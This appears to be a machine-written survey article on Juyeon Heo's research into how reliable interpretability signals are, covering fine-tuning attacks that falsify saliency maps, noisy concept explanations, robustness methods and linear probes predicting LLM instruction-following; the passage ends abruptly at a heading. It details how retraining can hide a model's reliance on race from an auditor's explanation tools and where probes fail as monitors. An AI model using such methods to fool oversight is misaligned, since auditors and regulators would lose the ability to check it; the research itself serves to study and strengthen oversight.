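# Juyeon Heo's research on how reliable interpretability signals are

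## Heo's research and what it means for an interpretability signal to be reliable

Juyeon Heo is a machine-learning researcher whose papers deal with explanations of neural networks and with whether people can depend on them. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a typed request, into an output through millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for an output straight off those numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover the reasons anyway. An interpretability signal is anything that a person reads off a model's internals or gradients and offers as evidence of what the model is doing. (A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one of the numbers feeding into it changes slightly.)

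Heo's work since 2019 includes evidence both for and against the reliability of interpretability signals. Some papers show that explanations of image classifiers are easy to falsify, or noisy even when no one has tampered with them. Two papers from 2024 report that the internal states of language models carry some information about whether the model will obey an instruction. These findings can both be true because the studies test different properties, all of which the word "reliable" covers.

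### Career and papers

Heo earned a bachelor's degree in business administration at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea and stayed for a master's in electrical and computer engineering with Taesup Moon. Heo's earliest paper on explanations, *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019), comes from that period. Heo and Sunghwan Joo, who contributed equally, and Moon found that a developer could retrain an image classifier so that its explanations changed radically while its accuracy barely changed.

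In the paper's motivating example, a company submits a model that predicts people's incomes, and a regulator wants to know whether it is accurate and fair. The regulator can easily check accuracy on data the model has not seen. To check fairness, the regulator has to find out whether the model relies on race, and an explanation tool is the obvious way to do that. Now suppose a lazy developer discovers that the model does rely on race and, instead of fixing it, adjusts the model until the tool stops showing the problem. The regulator has neither the original model nor the training data, and so has nothing to compare the explanation with.

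In 2020 Heo spent some months at the Technical University of Berlin with Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-invented one of the explanation methods fooled in the 2019 paper. She began her doctorate at Cambridge under Adrian Weller in October 2021. Her profile on the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's website, *Juyeon Heo*, lists her interests as trustworthy AI, "especially in interpretability, causality, and fairness". It also mentions work on defending against the kind of problem shown in the 2019 paper, using interpretation methods that hold up when the input or model is manipulated.

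From March to September 2024, Heo was an intern with a health AI team at Apple. The internship led to two papers on large language models, the networks that learn to continue text and that chat assistants run on. In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked inside these models for a sign that they would comply with a request. In the companion paper, *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how well models can judge whether they have complied, using measures including the confidence a model reports when asked. In June 2025, Heo became a student researcher at Google, on a team that works on the factual accuracy of its Gemini models.

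Heo led or co-led some, but not all, of the papers that carry her name. Besides the 2019 paper and the two from Apple, these include *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) with Vihari Piratla, *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2023) with Matthew Wicker, and a 2023 paper on magnetic resonance imaging. She was also first author of *LLMs on interactive feature collections with implicit dynamic decision strategy* (2025), a study of how language models gather facts by asking questions, as a doctor does in making a diagnosis. Heo, Piratla and colleagues found that the models often miss key information or ask for the same thing twice.

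She also co-authored papers that others led, based on the author order in *Juyeon Heo*, her page in the computer science bibliography dblp. Joo led *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2022), and Naveen Raman led a study of models that reason through human-named concepts. Another joint paper, *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023), matters a good deal to the question of reliability. Heo is its second author, and most of the credit for its argument should go to Piratla, the first author. Neither dblp, as of February 4, 2026, nor ML Anthology's *Heo, Juyeon* lists a 2026 paper by Heo.

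These papers refer to trustworthy AI and reliable agents. The University of Cambridge's *Juyeon Heo receives an Apple Scholar in AIML PhD fellowship* described the aim of the research as trustworthy AI in healthcare. The word "safe" appears in connection with the Apple papers. The slides by Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?*, call precise instruction-following a key to "safe and useful personal AI agents", and Heo, Xiong and colleagues presented the confidence paper at a 2024 workshop on safe generative AI. "Safe" here mostly means that an assistant keeps to the limits its user has set, and none of this is a general position on AI safety. The papers can be read together as evidence about how far interpretability can support oversight, but that is an inference from them, and Heo has not announced it as a view.

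### What the signals take in and give out

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores how much each part of an input mattered to a model's prediction. In a photograph, the parts are usually pixels or patches. Heo and colleagues write the map as h = I(x, c; w), where I is the explanation method, x the input, c the class (one possible answer) and w the model's weights (the numbers it learned). Each map explains one class, so a picture of an elephant and a fire engine should get one map for "elephant" and another for "fire engine".

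The simplest method uses the gradient as the map. Suppose a toy classifier takes three pixels and computes its score for "elephant" as 3 times the first, minus 2 times the second, plus 0 times the third. The gradient is (3, −2, 0), so brightening the first pixel raises the score, brightening the second lowers it, and brightening the third has no effect. In a real network, the gradient differs from picture to picture, and the raw maps look speckled. The 2019 paper also covers two methods that produce cleaner maps. Grad-CAM works from a late layer of the network, so its maps are coarse. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the final score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a positive or negative share.

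A saliency map shows which parts of an image matter to a model's prediction, but not what the model is responding to there. If the map highlights the left side of a bird, the model could be responding to the wing, the colour or the texture of the feathers. A concept explanation addresses this by scoring how much each human-named concept, such as "wing", matters to the model's predictions. The user supplies a model, a collection of inputs and a list of concepts, specified with words or example pictures. One way to compute the scores is to estimate how strongly each concept is present in each picture, then find the weighted sum of those estimates that best reproduces the model's own outputs. The weights are the concept scores, so the explanation for a classifier's "gull" output might be 0.8 for "wing" and 0.1 for "sand". Both steps involve estimation and can introduce errors, so Piratla and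 colleagues argue that concept scores should be reported with their uncertainty.

The language-model papers use a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal states to predict some property. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Real states have thousands of entries, but suppose they had only two and the probe's weights were (1, −1). A prompt that puts the model in state (2, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, and one that puts it in state (1, 3) scores 1 − 3 = −2. If the researcher reads any score above zero as "will follow the instruction", the probe predicts success for the first prompt and failure for the second. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible states. When the property is whether the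 model followed its instruction, this is the instruction-following direction, which Heo and colleagues call a "dimension".

Unlike the saliency methods that produce heatmaps, a probe is trained to detect something the researcher has chosen and labelled. It will use anything in the state that correlates with those labels.

### Scoring a probe with AUROC

The Apple papers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a probe's scores separate successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

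Take four responses, two that followed the instruction and two that did not. The probe gave the successes 0.9 and 0.4, and the failures 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a success with a failure. The 0.9 beats both failures. The 0.4 beats 0.2 but loses to 0.6. The success wins three pairs out of four, so the AUROC is 0.75. (A tie would count as half a win.)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all four were divided by ten, it would still be 0.75, but a user who took 0.09 as a probability of success would then be badly misled. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common failures are, which is a real limitation for oversight. If a reviewer rechecks every response that scores below 0.5, the example gives them two to read, one of which is a failure. If there were instead a hundred successes, fifty at 0.9 and fifty at 0.4, and the same two failures, the AUROC would still be 0.75,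 but the reviewer would have to read 51 responses to find one failure and would still miss the one at 0.6.

### Four questions about reliability

A "reliable" interpretability signal could mean one that is faithful, stays the same when irrelevant things change, predicts correctly on new kinds of cases, or alters the model's behavior when someone changes the signal. A signal can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

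Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what produced the model's output. Heo and colleagues used a fairly direct check of this for saliency maps in 2019. They disturbed the parts of the picture that the map ranked highest, then the next highest, and measured how fast the model's score for the right answer fell. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, and at least faster than when parts are disturbed in random order. The check has a weakness, since a picture with pieces missing is unlike the pictures the model was trained on, but it compares the map with the model's behaviour rather than with a person's idea of a sensible explanation.

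Reliability is harder to establish for a probe. Suppose a model obeyed mostly short prompts and disobeyed mostly long ones. A probe could then score well by detecting length, and its designer might mistakenly conclude that it had found where the model represents compliance. The title of *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes this kind of confusion. The name "instruction-following direction" also suggests that the direction tracks a single thing, but Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) ask whether instruction following is a single process.

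Stability is hard to judge because it depends on which changes count as irrelevant. Earlier researchers had shown that adding the same constant to all the input data could alter several kinds of explanation, which is clearly a fault. But a heatmap can also be too stable. In a 2018 test that the 2019 paper discusses, Julius Adebayo and others scrambled a model's weights and found that some popular heatmaps hardly changed, so those heatmaps could not have revealed much about the model. Grad-CAM passed that test but failed the one by Heo and colleagues, which changed the weights while keeping the accuracy about the same.

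Retraining may have altered the model's actual reasoning in the 2019 test, in which case the explanation should change too. Equal accuracy does not rule this out, since two models can reach the same answers by different routes. Judging whether an explanation is stable therefore depends on judging whether it is faithful, which is why the paper includes the disturbance check. In the model tested, the old heatmap still matched what the retrained model relied on, while the new one did worse than random order.

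A good score on held-out examples does not show that a signal will predict well on new kinds of case if those examples resemble the training ones. The instruction-following paper distinguishes two kinds of new case. The first is a new task under a familiar rule, such as "include these keywords" applied to a cover letter when the probe was trained on poems. The second is a new instruction type, meaning a family of instructions with a different checking rule, such as a limit on length. The probes performed much better on new tasks than on new instruction types. The second kind would matter especially to an overseer, because users keep inventing rules that nobody had in mind when training the probe.

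Answering the remaining question requires an intervention such as steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal state to change its output. Take the earlier state (1, 3), which scored −2. Adding the direction (1, −1) twice gives (3, 1), which scores 2, so the probe now predicts success. But the probe's score would have risen whether or not the direction had anything to do with compliance. The test is whether the model follows the instruction more often than it does without steering, and more often than after a push in a random direction, since any push may change what a model writes. Heo and colleagues ran that comparison, and steering did help. Some doubt about faithfulness remains, because adding a direction can change the output even if the model wasn't using that direction before the intervention.

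The confidence paper is also mostly about prediction, but it compares the internal signal with the model's own stated confidence. The paper led by Piratla is closest to stability, since it concerns how reliably a concept score stays the same when someone estimates it again. No study in the group tests one signal on all four questions. For example, the 2019 paper did not test whether a heatmap could predict a model's mistakes, and neither of the Apple papers tested whether a developer could retrain a language model so that a probe would falsely indicate compliance.

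## Explanations of image classifiers that were manipulated or noisy

Two models can give the same answer on every available example and still have completely different gradients. Suppose a model estimates people's incomes from two features: x1, which is 1 for members of one ethnic group, and x2, which is 1 for people living in one neighbourhood. Both are otherwise 0. In a completely segregated town, x1 and x2 are always equal, so the models f = x1 and g = x2 give the same estimate for everyone in town, and testing their accuracy on the town's data can't distinguish them. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a gradient-based explanation puts all the weight on ethnicity for f and all of it on neighbourhood for g. The model 3x1 − 2x2 also gives the same estimates, but its gradient, (3, −2), suggests that living in the neighbourhood lowers the estimate.

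Photographs leave far more room for this because they contain thousands of pixels, many of which vary together. Heo and colleagues took advantage of that in 2019 by fine-tuning trained image classifiers (continuing their training) to change the heatmaps.

### How well the manipulation worked

The study used three well-known networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Some of the fine-tuning was meant to produce useless heatmaps, such as ones that highlight the frame of every picture or no longer highlight the regions that used to rank highest. Some was meant to produce false heatmaps by swapping the explanations for the elephant and the fire engine in pictures containing both.

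Top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the network's first guess is right, typically fell by about 2 percentage points. The largest drop was 3.1 points, from 76.1% to 73.0%, for ResNet50. Top-5 accuracy, the share for which the right answer is among the first five guesses, fell by about 1 point. A regulator who had never seen the original model would have no reason to suspect manipulation from an accuracy of 73%.

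Heo and colleagues measured success as the share of 10,000 pictures whose heatmaps changed by more than a threshold they had set. Removing the highlights from Grad-CAM's top-ranked regions worked best, with success rates of 96.0% on VGG19, 98.3% on DenseNet121 and 99.9% on ResNet50. The swap between elephant and fire engine, tested on 200 composite pictures, depended heavily on the network. It succeeded about 95% of the time on VGG19 when they targeted layer-wise relevance propagation, but only 0% to 4% on DenseNet121, whether they targeted that method or Grad-CAM. The strict threshold may account for part of that failure, since some of the DenseNet121 heatmaps looked altered.

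Fooling one explanation method sometimes fooled the others. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of the manipulation meant to make heatmaps highlight the frame.

| Network | Method targeted | Grad-CAM | Relevance propagation | Simple gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Relevance propagation | 0.8 | 87.5 | 66.8 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50 | Relevance propagation | 42.1 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
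| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet121 | Relevance propagation | 35.7 | 26.6 | 88.2 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8 | 0.4 | 92.1 |

The 26.6% for relevance propagation on DenseNet121 is the lowest rate at which any useless-heatmap attack in the study fooled the method it targeted. Oddly, the same fine-tuning fooled the simple gradient 88.2% of the time. A regulator who ran several methods on one of these models would often have seen them disagree, but could not have told from the disagreement alone which heatmap to believe.

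SmoothGrad was much harder to manipulate. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. On VGG19, Heo and colleagues could make the SmoothGrad heatmaps look convincingly wrong only with a loss of around 10 points in top-5 accuracy, which a regulator might well notice. But adding small random noise to a manipulated model's weights neither exposed the manipulation nor undid it.

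They also simulated their lazy developer scenario with a standard dataset on adult incomes. The original classifier's explanation gave high importance to race and sex. Fine-tuning hid both from the explanation and left accuracy essentially unchanged.

### Whether the model's reasoning changed as well

The objection remains that fine-tuning may have changed what the classifiers relied on, which would make the new heatmaps accurate. This happens in the segregated town example when a developer replaces f with g.

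But a gradient can also change without any real change in what the model depends on, because it describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input. For example, the model x1 + 0.01 sin(100·x2) has a gradient of (1, 1) where x2 is 0, so a heatmap would show the two features as equally important there. Yet no change to x2 from that point can move the output by more than 0.01.

To find out which of these had happened, Heo and colleagues disturbed parts of each picture in the order ranked by the old heatmap, in the order ranked by the new one, and in random order. They tested both the original DenseNet121 and a version with manipulated Grad-CAM heatmaps. Following the old ranking reduced both models' performance almost identically, while following the new ranking did less damage than random order in both. So the manipulated model still depended on the regions the old heatmap highlighted,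 and the new heatmap was false.

I would rely most on the first of those findings, because even unmanipulated heatmaps can perform worse than a random ordering. *AgroVisNet* gives an example.

*AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a plant disease classifier that had not been manipulated. Deleting pixels in heatmap order gave scores of 0.356 and 0.340, against 0.225 for random order, where lower means a faster collapse. The leaf filled most of the frame, so plenty of evidence remained after the top-ranked patch was deleted. By contrast, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that deletion in Grad-CAM order worked about 2.6 times faster than random deletion on pictures in which a hand carries the evidence. A heatmap can do worse than random order for several reasons, but a false heatmap would not explain why the old ranking kept working on the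 manipulated DenseNet121.

Other faithfulness tests can disagree with deletion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes removing the top-ranked features from keeping only those features, and the two tests can conflict in a very simple model. If a classifier outputs "yes" when either of two features is present, and both are, removing one doesn't change the output, but keeping only that one is enough to preserve it. The plant classifier's heatmaps showed the same pattern. They failed the deletion test but beat the random control when the researchers restored pixels instead. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), results also depend on the size of the disturbed patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

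Heo and colleagues published their check only for DenseNet121 with one kind of Grad-CAM manipulation. The check can't show whether the income classifier still relied on race, which the regulator in their example needs to know.

Grad-CAM had already passed the weight-scrambling test that Adebayo and others introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Guided backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines, was among the methods that failed, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts. Passing shows that a heatmap depends on the weights, but that dependence also lets a developer alter the heatmap by altering the weights. A method that ignored the weights would resist the 2019 manipulation but be useless for explaining the model. The results of the sanity checks also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that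 guided backpropagation passed when the task was designed to control for confounding factors.

### Noise in concept explanations

Concept explanations can go wrong without any tampering. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, showed that explanations of the same model vary with the pictures and the list of concepts that the user supplies. In one demonstration, a small network separated red and green images from blue and white ones. When the supplied pictures contained no red, most methods misjudged how much "red" mattered. The researchers also tried the equivalent concepts "red or blue" and "blue or red", which are useless for the task because they cover one colour from each group. One existing method still scored them −75.4 and 21.9.

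Adding concepts to the list, even to be thorough, also makes the top of the ranking less trustworthy. Suppose that the one relevant concept scores exactly 1, and that each irrelevant concept's score is independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each irrelevant concept then has about a 97.7% chance of scoring below 1. The relevant concept ranks first only if all n irrelevant concepts score below 1, which has a probability of 0.977 to the power n. That is 79% for 10 irrelevant concepts, 32% for 50 and 1% for 200.

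Real concept scores are not independent, so the percentages only illustrate the trend, but an experiment showed it too. Piratla and colleagues used 12 relevant concepts to explain a classifier of cars and planes, then added as many as 50 animal names to the list. Two existing methods ranked the relevant concepts lower as the list grew.

Their own estimator, U-ACE, estimates how uncertain each concept is. It uses CLIP, a network that compares pictures with phrases, to score how strongly a concept such as "wing" is present in each picture. It then checks how well the internal states of the model under study can reproduce those scores. A poor match means a wide margin of error. When U-ACE fits a weighted sum of concepts to the model's outputs, it pulls every weight towards zero, more strongly for concepts with wider margins.

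In a simplified version of the theory, a concept whose ordinary score would be a/b instead gets a/(b + λσ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise and λ sets how strongly noise shrinks the score. If a and b are both 1 and λ is 10, a concept with little noise (σ = 0.1) scores 0.91, while a noisy one (σ = 1) scores 0.09. The drawback is that a noisy concept can still matter. If the estimator can barely detect the concept "race", a score near zero is no evidence of fairness, and an auditor would also have to look at the reported uncertainty.

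Piratla and colleagues tested U-ACE on a scene classifier with about 730 concepts, converting every score to a rank between 0 and 1. Switching from one picture collection to another changed U-ACE's ranks by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for earlier methods. U-ACE also came closest to a reference explanation that used human labels, with an average difference of 0.09 on one collection and 0.11 on the other; the best earlier results were 0.13 and 0.18. In a separate test on 40 object categories with known misleading cues, such as a door in pictures of doormats, U-ACE placed the cue among its top 50 concepts for 36 categories, compared with 31 for the best alternative.

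However, the reference explanation is also unstable. Its ranks moved by 0.41 between the two collections, and poor concept detection cannot be the cause because the explanation used human labels. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in what the collections contain, and U-ACE is steady partly because it scores rare concepts near zero.

Concept explanations also rely on the assumption that a score labelled "tail colour" is based on the tail. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this on models that predict concepts first and then use only those predictions to reach an answer. A journal published the study in 2025, with Heo as third author. In bird photographs, covering the body part that a concept refers to changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107.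 The gap was wider in photographs of everyday objects, at 0.144 against 0.095. When a bird's tail was hidden, the model still predicted the tail's colour from the head or body. Such predictions are often right because the colours of a bird's parts are correlated, but a reader of the explanation would wrongly believe that the model had used the tail.

### Attempts at repair

Heo co-wrote three papers on making explanations, or the models behind them, more robust. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) compute guaranteed bounds on how much a gradient-based explanation can change. For example, a model that outputs 2x has a gradient of 2, and if an attacker can change the weight by at most 2.5%, the gradient must stay between 1.95 and 2.05. They carry ranges like this through every layer of a network, forwards and backwards, and train the network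 to keep the final ranges narrow. Of the methods they compared, only theirs produced certified explanations on all six datasets, which included credit records and small medical images. Accuracy on images of skin conditions fell by 5%.

For the medical images, the guarantee covers changes of up to 2.5% in each weight, and Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that some model outside that range will always have a corrupted gradient. A developer could also manipulate the model first and have it certified afterwards, in which case the guarantee would apply to the false explanation. The version that covers changes to the input is more useful here. If the gradient barely changes across a region, it correctly predicts how the output changes there, which rules out steep ripples like the sine term above. Wicker and colleagues found some support for this when they planted bias in financial data: the bias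 was easier to detect from the gradients of their models than from those of other models.

*Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, by Joo, Jeong and colleagues, deals with attacks that invisibly change the picture rather than the model. It builds on a 2019 geometric account by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and others. The boundary between a typical network's answers has many sharp bends, so a tiny change to the picture can turn the gradient in a new direction. Earlier defences penalised the distance between the gradients at neighbouring points, but training can lower that penalty just by shrinking the gradients. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart. Dividing both by 100 reduces the distance to 0.014, but they remain perpendicular, and the heatmaps look as different as before because software rescales them for display.

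Joo and colleagues therefore penalised the angle as well. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, the similarity between the heatmaps of a picture and a slightly noisy copy rose from 0.790 to 0.942, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. When they made the angle penalty too strong, the heatmaps were extremely stable but highlighted edges whatever the picture showed, so users could learn very little about the model from them. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that training on adversarial examples made heatmaps sparser but could make them less stable by one measure. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps restored the stability.

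The remaining repair uses human explanations. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023), these are masks that mark the irrelevant parts of each training picture, such as the background behind a leaf. Earlier methods trained the model until its own heatmap was blank in those parts. But a gradient can be zero at every training example while the output still varies between them, so a blank heatmap doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the background. Heo and colleagues instead altered the irrelevant parts directly and trained the model to give the same answer.

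They tested this on pictures of healthy and diseased leaves with the background replaced by a uniform colour. Accuracy in the worst category was 54.8% with ordinary training, 68.2% with the best earlier method, and 80.1% with a combination of the old and new approaches. The model's behaviour improved because training relied less on the heatmap as a target. The approach requires someone to know in advance which parts of an image are irrelevant.

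### Explanations between parties with opposed interests

These repairs mostly help a developer who wants honest explanations. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that the harder case, which is the usual one in law, is when the provider and the recipient of an explanation want different things. Many explanations fit the same decision, and the provider can pick a convenient one without fine-tuning the model. The 2019 results strengthen that argument because they show that the provider can also exploit the choice of model. A regulator who could choose the explanation method, keep it secret until the model was submitted and perturb the inputs independently would be better placed than one who received a finished heatmap.

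*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) shows that newer, CLIP-based models are also vulnerable. An attacker can steer their explanation maps towards a chosen target without changing their predictions.

Attribution scores can also be only partly right without an attack. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a popular way of dividing credit for an output among its inputs, on 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal states into simpler components. It compared each feature's SHAP score with the effect of steering that feature. The scores tracked the size of the effects modestly, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 for two kinds of classifier, but did not reliably predict whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The linear classifier's own weights predicted direction better,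 with a correlation of 0.41.

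## Predicting from internal states whether a language model will follow an instruction

In the instruction-following study that came out of the Apple internship, Heo and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could predict if a language model's response would comply with an instruction. The probe used the model's internal state after it had processed the prompt and before it had written anything, whereas a heatmap or a concept score explains a prediction the model has already made. The study's example is an assistant that plans exercise for someone with bad knees. If the assistant is going to ignore an instruction to avoid knee-heavy movements, it would help to know before the user gets the plan.

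### Five instruction types and 100 tasks

IFEval, a widely used benchmark, consists of instructions that a program can check. It has 25 instruction types with roughly 20 tasks each, but the tasks differ from type to type, so a probe trained on it could learn to detect details of the task rather than compliance. Heo and colleagues therefore built a simpler dataset that pairs each of five instruction types with the same 100 tasks. The instructions require a response to include certain keywords, avoid certain words, use a word a minimum number of times, contain a minimum number of placeholders in square brackets, or end with an exact phrase. The details vary to suit the task. For example, a résumé for a software engineer must not contain "experience", and a joke about programmers must not contain "programmers".

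They gave these prompts to four chat models from 2023 and 2024: the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, and Phi-3-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters. Each model always wrote its most probable next word, so each prompt produced one fixed response, which a program marked as a success or a failure. The researchers then trained probes on internal states from three depths in each network, taken before the response, halfway through it and at its end.

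Heo and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the tasks and tested them on the rest to see whether they worked on new tasks. Probes using the pre-response state from the earliest of the three layers had AUROCs ranging from 0.74 for Mistral to 0.88 for Phi-3. Probes using states from the end of the response did about as well, at 0.72 to 0.86, while those using states from the middle were barely better than chance.

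To test the probes on new instruction types, the researchers trained them on four types and tested them on the fifth. Average AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.56. For example, a probe trained on keyword instructions was almost useless for predicting whether the model would end its response with the right phrase.

Four types are not many to learn from, so Heo and colleagues tried again with a larger set. They describe it as 25 types in the main text, but according to the appendix they dropped two that combine instructions, leaving 23. The average scores for the pre-response state were still between 0.44 and 0.57. The extreme scores for some individual categories, such as 0.94 for punctuation on Mistral and 0.12 for response language on the larger Llama, mean little. Mistral followed the punctuation rule only 6% of the time, or in about one of 20 tasks.

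### Compliance or instruction type

A probe could also achieve these scores on unseen tasks by identifying the type of instruction in a prompt and applying what it has learned about how often the model follows that type. It would not need to detect anything about the particular response to come.

Suppose there are two types with 100 prompts each, and the model follows the instruction in 90% of the prompts of one type and 50% of the other. A probe that detects only the type gives every prompt of the easier type the same high score and every other prompt the same low score. The 140 successes and 60 failures form 8,400 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher score in 90 × 50 = 4,500 pairs and the lower score in 50 × 10 = 500. The remaining 3,400 are ties and count half. The AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700)/8,400, or about 0.74, even though the probe can't distinguish a success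 from a failure within either type.

The actual success rates were further apart than that. According to the paper's appendix, the smaller Llama included required keywords 79% of the time but avoided forbidden words only 19% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to all five types, using the appendix's success rates, and compares the results with those of the pre-response probes.

| Model | Probe on unseen tasks | Instruction type alone | Probe on unseen types |
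|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Predicting from the instruction type and its success rate would have beaten the probe on every model. Phi-3 always met the word-frequency requirement, however, and leaving that type out lowers its figure from 0.91 to 0.88, which ties with the probe. The calculation also ranks the four models in the same order as the probes.

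This doesn't prove that the probes relied on instruction type, and it wouldn't apply if the researchers had trained a separate probe for each type. But they describe a single split of the 100 tasks, with all five types on both sides, which implies one probe trained on all five types. Scores within each type on unseen tasks would settle the question, but the October 2024 version of the paper doesn't include them. Using the same tasks for every type stopped the probe from exploiting differences between tasks but left instruction type as the most obvious systematic difference between prompts.

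Other results also fit this explanation. When every test prompt belongs to one new type, recognising the type can't help, so AUROC should fall to about 0.5, as it did. Heo and colleagues infer that different types have different geometries in the model's internal space, but the drop would also occur if the probes had never captured any information about success within a type. The state at the end of a response predicts no better than the state before it, which is odd because by the end the model has already either complied or failed. This would make sense if the probe were using something available at both points, such as the type. The best evidence for a signal that carries over to new types comes from the keyword-inclusion instruction, where probes trained on the other types reached 0.63 to 0.68 on two of the models.

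Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, measured a similar problem. The study used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which of five ingredients, including garlic and heavy cream, the model would leave out of a recipe. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing the most common outcome overall. But the model left out heavy cream in 94% of recipes and garlic in only 19%, so predicting from each ingredient's omission rate alone scores 77.4%. The probe beat this baseline by 6.4 percentage points, and nearly all of that gain came from soy sauce and sugar. Even that gain may reflect the dish, since a Scandinavian salmon recipe would not contain soy sauce anyway.

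"Know" has a limited meaning in the title of the instruction-following paper. The published version uses "knowing internally" to mean that a model's states contain information that correlates with success. A successful probe shows that someone outside the model can decode this information, but it is not evidence that the model is aware of what it is about to do.

### Steering and rephrasing

Heo and colleagues used steering to test whether a probe's direction affects the model's behaviour. They replaced the pre-response state R with R + αD, where D is the probe's direction and α sets the size of the change. They chose α separately for each model and instruction type, using a tenth of the data. The table gives the percentage of instructions that each model followed.

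| Model | No steering | Random direction | Instruction-following direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57 | 55 | 59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 61 | 54 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 56 | 64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 71 | 63 | 74 |

With about 500 prompts per model, these gains amount to 10 to 30 extra successes. GPT-4 also graded how well the responses did the underlying task, and the share of compliant responses with high grades stayed the same or rose slightly.

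The researchers fitted the direction on the same prompts they then steered. They also fitted it on 70% of the data and steered the other 30%, and they describe the results as similar but slightly worse, so overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The comparison with random directions is less solid for the larger Llama, where the success rate had a standard deviation of 12 points over three runs, so steering in some random directions may have done no harm.

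It is also unclear what steering changed. The researchers steered in the last layer because the results there were less sensitive to α, although the probes had generally predicted best in an earlier layer. In these networks, a last-layer state is used only to choose the next word or word fragment. If the researchers altered just the pre-response state, as their description suggests, steering could affect compliance only by changing how the response began. A different opening can lead to a different answer, but changing the opening is not the same as strengthening a decision to obey.

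Alessandro Stolfo and others found their steering directions differently in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, published at the same 2025 conference. They took the model's state for a prompt with an instruction and subtracted its state for the same prompt without one. If the states were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the steering vector would be (2, 0). This vector represents a particular request, such as a format or a length limit, whereas the probe's direction is supposed to represent success at any request. Stolfo's vectors improved compliance on four models and could work even when the prompt omitted the instruction. They don't rely on a direction common to all instructions, which is an advantage because the probes transferred poorly. *RealControlBench* (2026) has since made steering without a written instruction a standard test, with five checkable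 requirements that include capitalisation, length and punctuation.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) found that a linear probe can separate instruction representations, but that these representations affect the output non-linearly. Representations of the task formed in early layers appear to select which pathways later layers use to carry it out. This would help to explain why pushing the representations along a single direction has such modest effects. It also means that information about the kind of task, which a probe would need to recognise task types, is available early.

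Heo and colleagues then tried to interpret their direction by altering prompts in three ways. They replaced the task with one that should be either more familiar or less familiar to the model, made the instruction easier by asking for fewer keywords, or reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning. For each prompt, they averaged the internal states from five altered versions and subtracted the original state. They measured how closely the resulting change aligned with the instruction-following direction, and found the closest alignment when they reworded the prompt.

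They conclude that models may fail at simple instructions because of how the prompt encodes them, and that this is why rewording a prompt often helps. The evidence is thin for such a general claim, since it comes from two Llama models and 20 prompts, all telling the model to avoid certain words. The analysis also measures how rewording moves prompts in the internal space, but doesn't show that the model was more likely to obey the ones that moved furthest in the right direction. The results are still a reason to test any such probe on paraphrases.

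### Whether there is a signal before the response

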